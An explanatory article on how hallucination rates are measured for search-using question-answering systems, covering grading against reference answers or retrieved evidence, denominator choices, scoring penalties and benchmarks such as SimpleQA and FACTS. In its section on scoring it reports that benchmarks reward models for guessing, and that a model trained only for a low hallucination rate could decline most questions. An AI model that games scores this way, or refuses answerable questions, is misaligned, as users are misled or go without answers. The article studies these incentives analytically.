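# Measuring hallucination in question answering with search: matching a reference answer versus being supported by the retrieved evidence

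## How a search-using system answers a question, and what can be checked

A question-answering system with search combines a language model with a search tool. It fetches passages from the web or a document collection and uses them to write an answer, usually with citations. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way when a question concerns recent events or details that may have changed since training. Search provides facts the model would otherwise lack and pages the reader can check. The answer can still be wrong because the model misreads a passage or adds details that no passage contains, or because a page is out of date.

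Developers and researchers often report such failures as a hallucination rate, which they measure in two main ways. An evaluator can compare the answer with one already known to be right, or check whether the text returned by the search supports the answer. The two checks can give different results for the same answer, so a system may do well on one and poorly on the other.

### From question to cited answer

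The simplest design searches once. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave it the name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words and used a neural network to turn each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. When a question came in, a second network turned it into a vector too, and the system took the k chunks whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's (k was 5 or 10 in training). A text-generating model called BART then read the question together with each chunk. For a question x, an answer y and a retrieved chunk z, one version of the system computes

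p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the k chunks. The first factor grows with how well the chunk matches the question. The second is the probability that BART writes y after reading x and z.

The formula allows answers that come from no retrieved chunk, because BART's parameters already store much of the information in its training data. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" and no retrieved text, it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. Every later system of this kind also draws on both retrieved text and the model's parameters, and the answer does not show which of the two a given word came from.

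In current products from OpenAI and Anthropic, the model controls the search. At each step it outputs either a request to a tool or the final answer. OpenAI lists three kinds of request that its reasoning models can make: search the web, open a page, and find a string within a page. The results go into the model's context, the text it works from, before the next step. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* gives the usual number of searches as one to three for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. The model may also answer a question about stable knowledge without searching. According to OpenAI, a non-reasoning model in the older design passes on the user's query and answers from the top results, while an agent analyzes the results and decides whether to keep searching.

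This difference affects measurement in practice. A fixed pipeline retrieves k passages, which anyone running it can save before the model starts writing. An agent gathers evidence over the course of a run, and a second run on the same question may visit different pages.

Anthropic's documentation includes a sample response to a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The model searches for "claude shannon birth date", the tool returns a Wikipedia page, and the model answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The citation gives the page's address and a quoted fragment. Anthropic caps these fragments at 150 characters, and this one gives the dates of Shannon's life and breaks off in a list of professions, so someone who reads only the fragment can confirm the date but not the town.

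A check on support has to specify its evidence set, the text against which it judges the answer. This can be everything the search returned, only the pages the answer cites, or only the quoted fragments. Outsiders cannot always obtain everything the search returned. Anthropic's tool returns each page's address and title as readable text but encrypts the page's content. OpenAI will list every address the model consulted, often more than the answer cites, but an address does not show the text the model saw. An outside evaluator may have to download the pages again, and they may have changed since the search. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can also write code that filters the results before they enter its context, so a downloaded page may contain sentences that never reached the model.

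### Three standards for an answer

An evaluator who has the question, the answer and perhaps the retrieved evidence can check the answer against a reference answer, that evidence, or the results of a new search of the open web.

A reference answer is the answer listed as correct in a benchmark. A grader, which may be a program or another model, compares the system's answer with it. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, a product that can always browse, on about four thousand short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA, and counted a hallucination whenever the model "answer[ed] the question incorrectly". The score did not depend on what the agent had read. This method works only for questions with short, settled answers, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

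Checking an answer against the retrieved evidence requires no such preparation, so it works on any question, including one a user has just typed. A judge, either a person or a model, breaks the answer into claims (single checkable statements) and decides whether the evidence set states or entails each one. The judge doesn't check whether the evidence is correct, so a claim copied from a mistaken page passes. A sentence copied from a relevant page also passes, even if it doesn't answer the question.

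Some evaluators check long answers that have no reference answer by running a new search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes one such method. An earlier model, o3, lists all the factual claims in a response that bear on the prompt. Another copy of o3 then takes the claims in batches of ten, browses the web, and marks each one true, false or unsure. Because this fact-checker also uses search, it has the weaknesses of a search-using system. OpenAI ran a related grader on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, and human reviewers agreed with its factuality verdicts 75% of the time. After looking through the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. That may well be right, but it is the developer's own judgment of the disputed cases.

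### An invented example: the Marrow Lane footbridge

Later sections also use this made-up example. The question is when the Marrow Lane footbridge opened, and the reference answer is 1962. There are two passages. Passage A gives 1962 as the opening year and doesn't name a designer. Passage B, an old leaflet, gives 1961. Here, an answer is correct if it matches the reference answer, and fully supported if the retrieved passage supports every claim in it.

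| | Retrieved | Answer | Correct? | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "1962" | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | B only | "1962" | Yes | No: B gives 1961 |
| 3 | B only | "1961" | No | Yes |
| 4 | A | "1964" | No | No: A gives 1962 |
| 5 | A | "1962, designed by Anna Berg" | Yes | No: A names no designer |

Three of the five answers are correct, two are fully supported, and only the first is both.

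Answer 2 has the right year but no visible source for it. The model may have produced 1962 from memory or by luck. This happens in real systems too. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions that people had put to Google, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A system that can only copy spans from its documents would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may not have come from memory, since, as Lewis and colleagues point out, a passage can hint at an answer without containing the exact words.

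Answer 3 accurately reflects the model's only source. The error came from the leaflet and from the search, which returned nothing better. A new fact-check would mark the answer false if it found passage A or a similar passage, but it could confirm the mistake if it found the same leaflet.

Answer 5 passes the grader because the question asked for a year and the year is right. The answer also names Berg as the designer, which the reference does not cover. A judge with passage A finds the year supported and the designer unsupported, but cannot tell whether Berg designed the bridge. Only evidence from outside passage A could settle that, which is the strongest reason to have the third standard.

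### Factuality, faithfulness and "hallucination"

Everyone would call answer 4 a hallucination, but people disagree about whether the term applies to answers 2, 3 and 5. This disagreement predates chatbots with search and comes from research on automatic summarization, where a model condenses a document. A summary is faithful if it is true to the document and factual if it is true of the world, and a model can fail at either. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) addressed "the faithfulness problem" in summaries, and Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured the two properties separately in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*.

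Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC news articles, each with one-sentence summaries by four models and an introductory sentence written by a journalist. Three annotators read each summary alongside its article and marked every part that the article did not support. These parts counted as hallucinations even if they were true. A hallucination was intrinsic if it misrepresented material in the article, and extrinsic if it added something that was not in the article, as answer 5 does with Anna Berg's name. In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the models' hallucinated summaries were true.

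The best model's summaries were faithful in 26.9% of cases. A further 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so roughly one in nine of the summaries that counted as hallucinated contained no falsehood that the annotators could find. By the same test, 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences contained hallucinations, mostly because a journalist writes the opening sentence with knowledge that the rest of the article does not repeat. Maynez and colleagues noted that the field had no consensus on whether a summary may contain true additions, and they chose to allow them. The case against allowing them is stronger for an answer with citations, since a reader who follows the link expects to find the claim there.

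Their results don't identify summaries that are faithful but false, because they checked the truth of unfaithful summaries only and counted every faithful summary as good. They also told annotators to treat a summary that contradicted its article as not factual. Both rules are sensible enough when the sources are BBC articles, but not when the source is whatever a search engine returns. Answer 3, which is faithful to a wrong leaflet, would count as a success, and answer 2, which is right but contradicts the leaflet, would count as false.

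Later authors have not kept "faithfulness" and "factuality" distinct. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, treat them as synonyms, writing of "faithfulness, or factuality, with respect to the input documents". The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more. Maynez and colleagues used it for text that the source does not support. Anthropic (2026) explains it to the public as "stating false information as if it were true", and tests for it with search switched off. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the response-level hallucination rate is the share of responses with any factual error, measured on conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error.

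GPT-5's error rates differ widely between tests. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI measured a 40% hallucination rate for the model's reasoning version, using reference answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that the web fact-check found 4.5% of the model's claims incorrect when browsing was on and the prompts were typical of real conversations. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports that Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems and runs a public leaderboard, measured a "grounded hallucination rate" of 1.4%. These figures are compatible because they come from different tasks, and the first counts wrong answers to questions while the second counts wrong claims within answers.

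## What a hallucination pass rate counts

A pass rate is the share of counted items that pass a stated check, and a hallucination rate is usually the share that fail. Both depend on four choices. The evaluator chooses the check, such as matching the reference answer or being supported by the retrieved evidence, and the unit, which can be a single claim or a whole answer. The evaluator also chooses the denominator, which is the set of items that count, and how to treat abstentions. These are responses that decline to answer, and they can count as passes, count as failures, or be excluded. Changing any of these choices can change the rate substantially, even if the answers stay the same.

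### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 70 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 10. Its wrong answers make up 20% of all questions, 22.2% of the 90 it attempted, and 66.7% of the 30 it did not answer correctly. The pass rate is 70% if a response must be correct to pass, and 80% if it only has to avoid being wrong, because the 10 declined questions then pass too.

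OpenAI's scores on SimpleQA's short factual questions show the same effect in real models without web access. In the table, the shares of correct and wrong answers are OpenAI's, every other response counts as an abstention, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures. The mini and nano models are smaller versions of gpt-5-thinking, and o4-mini is an older small model.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of those not correct |
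|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 5% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 58% | 31% | 74% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |

Nano gives wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions than the full-size model does. But it answers only 11% of the questions correctly, and about three quarters of the answers it attempts are wrong. Someone about to ask a question would want to know wrong answers as a share of all questions, while someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have would want them as a share of attempted questions. The last column covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

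Sometimes the counted questions change between rows of a single table. In *OrbitAI*, Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026) tested a workplace assistant on 100 questions about an invented company, 20 of which had no answer in the company's records. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored 1.00 on faithfulness without retrieval and 0.90 with every search tool available. The 1.00 covers only the 20 unanswerable questions, where declining counts as faithful, while the 0.90 covers all 100. Without retrieval, the model scored only 22.5% on correctness, and 20 of those points came from declining the unanswerable questions. Gupta and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two faithfulness scores. A reader who missed the warning could conclude that search made the model less faithful.

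### Claims and whole answers

In the Marrow Lane example, half the claims in "1962, designed by Anna Berg" pass the support check, but the answer as a whole fails. The gap between the pass rate per claim and the pass rate per answer grows with the number of claims. If each of an answer's n claims passes with probability q, independently of the others, the whole answer passes with probability qⁿ. For five claims at 0.95 each, that is 0.774, so 22.6% of answers fail when 5% of claims do.

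Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people with the same name will get several facts wrong in one response. The formula therefore overstates how many answers contain an error, though it gets the direction right.

The 4.5% error rate given earlier for GPT-5, on typical ChatGPT prompts with browsing on, comes from a chart in which OpenAI published both kinds of rate in August 2025:

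| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The 4.5% and 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The 4.5% is the share of claims that contain an error, including minor ones, while the 4.8% is the share of responses that contain at least one major error.

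The last column implies that gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, with an average of 0.34 wrong, and that o3 made about 8.8, with an average of 1.1 wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 70% of o3's would contain at least one. The reported shares are far lower, partly because they exclude responses with only minor errors and probably also because errors cluster in the same responses. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

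The measured improvement also depends on whether the unit is a claim or a response. The share of claims that were incorrect was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, while the share of responses with a major error was 78% lower. For gpt-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. A model can also lower its response-level rate by making fewer claims, which is a good reason to publish the number of correct claims. The same arithmetic gives about 6.5 claims per response for gpt-5-main and 7.8 for GPT-4o, so some of the 44% reduction may come from shorter answers.

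With long documents, the score can depend mostly on whether it counts whole tasks or individual criteria. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test with the legal AI company Harvey in which agents draft memos and other legal documents from a case file. Each task has 44 to 90 pass-or-fail criteria, with a median of 55. Three model judges grade each task, and the headline score is the share of judges who pass every criterion, averaged over tasks. Any task with a material hallucination, such as a specific claim with no basis in the file, scores zero. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 55 criteria would meet all of them in only about 6% of tasks.

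Abandoned tasks also score zero on this headline measure, but Artificial Analysis leaves them out of its separate count of hallucinations per task. An agent that abandoned its hardest tasks could therefore lower its hallucinations per task while its pass rate fell.

### Which questions, and with or without search

A model's rate also depends on what people ask it. OpenAI found that, with browsing on, 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that call for long factual answers and biographies. On the production prompts, 4.5% were incorrect. Much of the difference may be because facts about notable people and places are easy to look up, but OpenAI also graded the public and production prompts differently.

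OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on a much harder set, the user-flagged conversations mentioned earlier. It gives the share of responses with any factual error and how often a model repeats the specific error the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI picked these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so the rates describe hard cases, not average traffic. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it expects rates on this test to be much higher than in production.

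The 2026 response-level rate counts any error, whereas the 2025 rate counted only major errors. GPT-5's 4.8% is therefore not directly comparable with newer response-level figures, which use a different definition and a different set of prompts.

The way the conversations were selected makes it harder to compare models, even on the same set. Each conversation was included because a user thought an earlier model had made an error. That model would sometimes avoid the error by chance if asked again, so a new model can repeat fewer of the flagged errors without being more accurate. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.5, the selection puts it at a disadvantage against its successor. This problem affects the overall error measure less, and GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage on that measure was small.

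Other published rates come from tests without search. The SimpleQA figures above and Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 on factual questions are both closed-book, which means the model answers from memory. OpenAI says it tests without browsing because many developers who build on its models do not use it, although ChatGPT has it on by default. For the flagged conversations, OpenAI does not state in its written description whether search was on.

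A closed-book rate is partly relevant to a system with search, because the model may fall back on memory when a search finds nothing useful. But the rate cannot include errors from misreading a page or trusting an outdated one. OpenAI tests one version of the fallback directly, by giving a model a task that needs search while the search tool is unavailable and counting how often the model fails to say so. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

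### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test that produces some of the most startling hallucination rates in the press. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to measure what a model can recall without tools or supplied text. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and a grading model marks each response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

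hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This is the 66.7% from the worked example. The denominator excludes correct answers, so a model that got 2,999 of 3,000 questions right and guessed wrong on the other would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is third at 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model that small can reach 8% by declining to answer nearly every question. For example, a hypothetical model that answers 5% of questions correctly, answers 8% wrongly and declines 87% has a rate of 8.4%, even though most of its answers are wrong.

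Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answers about 12% of questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, which must be about 57%. *AA-Omniscience* therefore ranks it first for knowledge but far below a tiny model for avoiding hallucination. The gap was smaller for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which came first on accuracy and fifteenth on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

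A model's accuracy can also rise substantially while its hallucination rate stays the same. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original version of the test, yet The Decoder, a news site, reported a hallucination rate of 88% for both. If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% while its hallucination rate stays at 88%, its wrong answers fall from about 53% of all questions to about 35%, an improvement users would notice.

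Readers will misread these figures if they take the denominator to be all questions rather than only the responses that were not correct. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, wrote that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The same article places Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly. At most 55% of its responses were therefore not correct, and 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%, so Carbon gave wrong answers to at most about one question in 43. The misreading only makes Carbon's good result look worse, but it would suggest that Gemini 3 Pro was wrong on 88% of all questions.

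### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most question-answering benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rule helps hallucination persist. They first show why a model trained to imitate text will make factual errors even when the text contains none. Producing a valid statement is in a sense harder than judging whether a given statement is valid, and for many obscure facts a model has no good basis for judging. Later training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases. But developers want good benchmark results, and "I don't know" scores zero, just as a wrong answer does.

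The incentive follows from a short calculation. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. A model whose best answer has probability p of being right can expect p − k(1 − p) points from giving it. That is more than zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, k is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raises it to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that the model can use it to decide whether to answer.

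Suppose the system in the worked example now guesses on the ten questions it had declined and gets two right. Its accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, which helps it on any leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. But its wrong answers rise from 20 to 28, so with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, its score would fall from 50 to 44. Similarly, in the SimpleQA results, o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, 24% to 22%, but gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

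Artificial Analysis (2025) made the same complaint about existing benchmarks when it launched AA-Omniscience, whose net score applies the one-point penalty. At launch, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable 5.2's result of 67 comes from a newer set of questions, from which Artificial Analysis had removed those that were too easy for models.

*CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from Meta, penalizes incorrect answers from systems that search. It gives a perfect answer 1 point, an acceptable answer with minor flaws 0.5, a missing answer 0 and an incorrect answer −1, then averages over all questions. The system in the worked example scores 0.50 if its 70 correct answers are perfect. A system that answers 50 questions perfectly and declines the other 50 gets the same score. Many people would prefer one of these systems to the other,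 depending on what they use it for, but the average alone does not distinguish them. CRAG counts an answer as incorrect when it conflicts with the reference, so the penalty does not apply to a correct answer that lacks support in the retrieved evidence.

### Declining too often

A model that always responds "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but it is useless. If the only target is a hallucination rate that counts every abstention as a pass, a developer can reach it by training the model to decline. CRAG limits this by giving a model that always declines an average score of zero, which is lower than the score of any system with more right answers than wrong ones.

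Tests of abstention can fail to penalize a model for declining questions it should answer. OpenAI ran gpt-5-thinking on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that test whether a model declines when a question is ill-posed or unanswerable. OpenAI reported a recall of 0.53, up from 0.44 for o3. Recall is the share of cases calling for abstention in which the model abstained, so a model that declined every question would have a recall of 1.

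How often a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, slightly less than half of the additional answers were right. That might be acceptable to someone looking for leads to check, but not to someone looking up a drug dose. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer treats both cases the same, because it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Any such threshold also depends on how well the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

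A model with search can also decline wrongly by reporting that evidence is missing when it isn't. Gupta and colleagues asked who was responsible for a document-export feature. Llama 3.2, a small open model with all the search tools, replied that the document-export task did not exist in the workspace, although the task was there with its owner's name. This reply is a false statement about the records, and Gupta and colleagues gave it zero, but it could be counted as a cautious abstention under a lenient scoring rule.

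Gupta and colleagues' scoring program recognizes refusals by matching set phrases, and it missed some. Llama 3.2 without retrieval declined to answer two unanswerable questions and got no credit. Gupta and colleagues also later corrected the scoring of two Gemini responses. The main test set had only 80 questions, so those two changes raised Gemini's score from 83.75% to 86.25%.

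## Grading an answer against a reference

A benchmark's hallucination rate depends on how its grader decides whether an answer matches the reference. Some graders are programs that compare characters, and others are language models that compare meanings. A grader that is too strict fails correct answers, which then count as hallucinations.

### Comparing strings

Exact match, the least flexible method, passes an answer only if it is the same string as the reference after some tidying. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Newer implementations, such as the one in *BOS Summary* (2026), also convert everything to lowercase and collapse repeated spaces. If a question has several reference answers, matching any one is enough. For the Marrow Lane footbridge, "1962." passes, but "It opened in 1962" fails.

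When people answered the SQuAD questions, their answers exactly matched another person's only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from optional words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another wrote "movement of the monsoon trough".

Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. A program splits the answer and the reference into tokens, which here are roughly words, and counts how many they share. Then

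P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The human score on SQuAD rises to 86.8% by this measure. But F1 can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Suppose the reference for the footbridge were a full date, June 12, 1962. The answer "The footbridge opened to the public on June 12, 1962" has eight tokens without the articles, and three of them are in the reference. P is 3/8, R is 1, and F1 is 0.55. The wrong answer "June 12, 1961" shares two of its three tokens with the reference, so its F1 is 0.67. The correct answer scores lower because the extra words in its full sentence reduce P, while the wrong year counts as only one mismatched token in three.

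A containment check avoids this problem by passing any answer that includes the reference string. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar used this check in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2024) to label hallucinations on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with several accepted answers each. To test the check, they read 100 answers from the model Falcon-40B and took a majority vote on each. The check's result matched their vote on 98 of them.

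One of the two disagreements was over a question asking which item belonging to the Amazonian queen Hippolyte Hercules had to fetch. The model correctly answered the girdle of Hippolyte, but was marked wrong because the reference read "Magical Girdle". The other question asked which British prime minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton. The model only repeated the question, but was marked correct because the accepted answers included "Earl of Stockton" as well as Harold Macmillan. The two errors cancelled out, so the hallucination rate for the sample was still correct.

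The high agreement is probably due partly to TriviaQA's long lists of accepted answers. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human grading for five systems. On TriviaQA, string matching scored every system within five points of its human-graded accuracy and ranked the systems in the same order. On Natural Questions, it underrated them by 5 to 20 points and ranked last a system that human graders ranked third. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of string-matching failures on Natural Questions were answers equivalent in meaning to the reference.

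These errors can also affect when a system abstains. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) used exact-match grades to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence in its answers. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers in their test set and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. If a system gave only answers with at least 80% confidence, the chosen rules would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's unadjusted confidence would, but only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the rules again did worse than unadjusted confidence, but by a smaller margin that could be due to chance.

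### Using a model as the grader

A model grader takes as input the question, the reference, the answer and instructions on what counts as a match. It can match "Hippolyte's girdle" with "the magical girdle" and reject an answer that only repeats the question.

Some model graders give partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes one from the Ragas software library that uses two prompts. The reference and the answer appear in a different order in each, because order can influence a model's verdict. For each prompt, the model gives a score of 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact agreement. The grader divides both scores by 4 and averages them, so a 4 and a 2 give 0.75.

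Feng and colleagues compared several methods on five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Two people looked up the facts and labeled each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

| Grader | Average credit for wrong answers | Average credit withheld from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Token-overlap F1 | 6.9% | 66.6% |
| Containment | 5.8% | 28.4% |
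| Model, correct or incorrect | 2.7% | 19.8% |

The model grader had lower rates of both kinds of error than containment. It still denied correct answers about a fifth of the credit they deserved, largely because it was given only the reference lists, which omit some true answers. Feng and colleagues chose their sample partly by the answers' existing grades, so these rates may differ on an ordinary benchmark run.

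### SimpleQA

OpenAI designed SimpleQA to make grading easy. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, which human annotators wrote. Each had to have a single answer that would not change over time and that could be found by the end of 2023. For example, a question could ask "which city" two people met in, but not "where" they met, because the name of a law firm would also answer that.

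The questions also had to be hard, so annotators saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one was wrong. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer. OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers differed or if their sources came from fewer than two websites. About a third of the final answers are dates and about a quarter are people. Wikipedia is a source for roughly 3,500 of the questions.

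As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and traced 28 to problems with the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed. They therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty.

A ChatGPT model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if the contradiction is hedged. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst, a response that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk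 may have scored too is incorrect.

SimpleQA's headline score is an F-score. It uses the same averaging formula as token-overlap F1, but applies it to counts of whole answers. The two quantities it combines are the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

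The system in the earlier worked example, with 70 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, scores 140/190, or 73.7%.

Wei and colleagues point out that this score encourages a model to guess. A guess raises the score on average when its chance of being right exceeds half the current F-score, because each extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. This threshold is lower than the 50% that Wei and colleagues give. For the system above, it is 37%. If that system guessed on its ten abstentions and got four right, its F-score would rise to 74%, although six of the ten new answers would be wrong. The incentive is stronger for weaker models. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have raised its score on average. To avoid this problem, Wei and colleagues suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers.

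### SimpleQA Verified

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found that many of SimpleQA's questions were near-duplicates, including 119 that asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and that some reference answers were wrong. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut the set to 1,000 questions. They first removed questions that shared a source page or closely resembled each other, which left 2,664. They then dropped about 800 whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content, and rebalanced the topics and answer types. Next they removed questions whose sources gave conflicting answers, correcting references where they could. Finally, they discarded some questions that all the leading models answered correctly, so that later models would have room to improve.

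The original SimpleQA instructions required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure. SimpleQA Verified instead lists an accepted range for each question, typically 1% either side for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, while small counts must be exact. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 is now correct, though it was wrong under the old rule. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

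The new instructions also change the grading of responses that list several guesses. The original instructions include an example response that gives three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters, one of them right, and grade it incorrect. The new instructions grade an almost identical response as not attempted, because it does not commit to any of the guesses. Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that listing guesses never earns credit. But the change also reclassifies some wrong answers as abstentions, which lowers any hallucination rate measured as the share of all questions answered wrongly.

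When choosing among similar questions for SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues favored ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This puts those three models at a disadvantage and may also affect newer models from the same developers. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 4.4 points lower, while the average across all the models hardly changed.

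### Adding search

Search makes SimpleQA easy. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified with an F-score of 55.6%, and GPT-5 scored 52.3%. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect performance with tools, so they recommend the benchmark only for testing what a model knows from memory. The high scores with tools are unsurprising, since every question came with a web page that answers it.

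The remaining differences between systems that search may come from their search tools. Linkup, which sells web search to AI developers, published SimpleQA scores for several fast search services, including 92% for its own product and 79% for Tavily's. A vendor's comparison is weak evidence for how the services rank, but a 13-point gap suggests that the choice of search service can greatly affect scores.

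Google's FACTS benchmark suite includes a harder test for systems that search. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its 1,884 questions, which are of four types:

| Type | Questions | How Google made them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search would not answer | How many solo albums had the person with 2017's most-followed Instagram account released by then? (Two) |
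| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | A program replaced a name in a question with a description | In which month of 2017 did a drug, identified only by a database code, get orphan status in Europe? (October) |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini combined facts from several Wikipedia articles | What is the sum of three boxers' birth years? (5821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | A program linked facts in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database | What was the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

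Three people checked every question and answer. Google kept a question only if all three considered it correct and it had a single answer unlikely to change within five years. Google then removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search.

Every model uses the Brave Search API, with the same description of how it works. This removes the differences between search services that affect SimpleQA scores, though models can still differ in what they search for and when they stop. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the final response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its input includes the question, the response and the reference, but not the pages the model retrieved.

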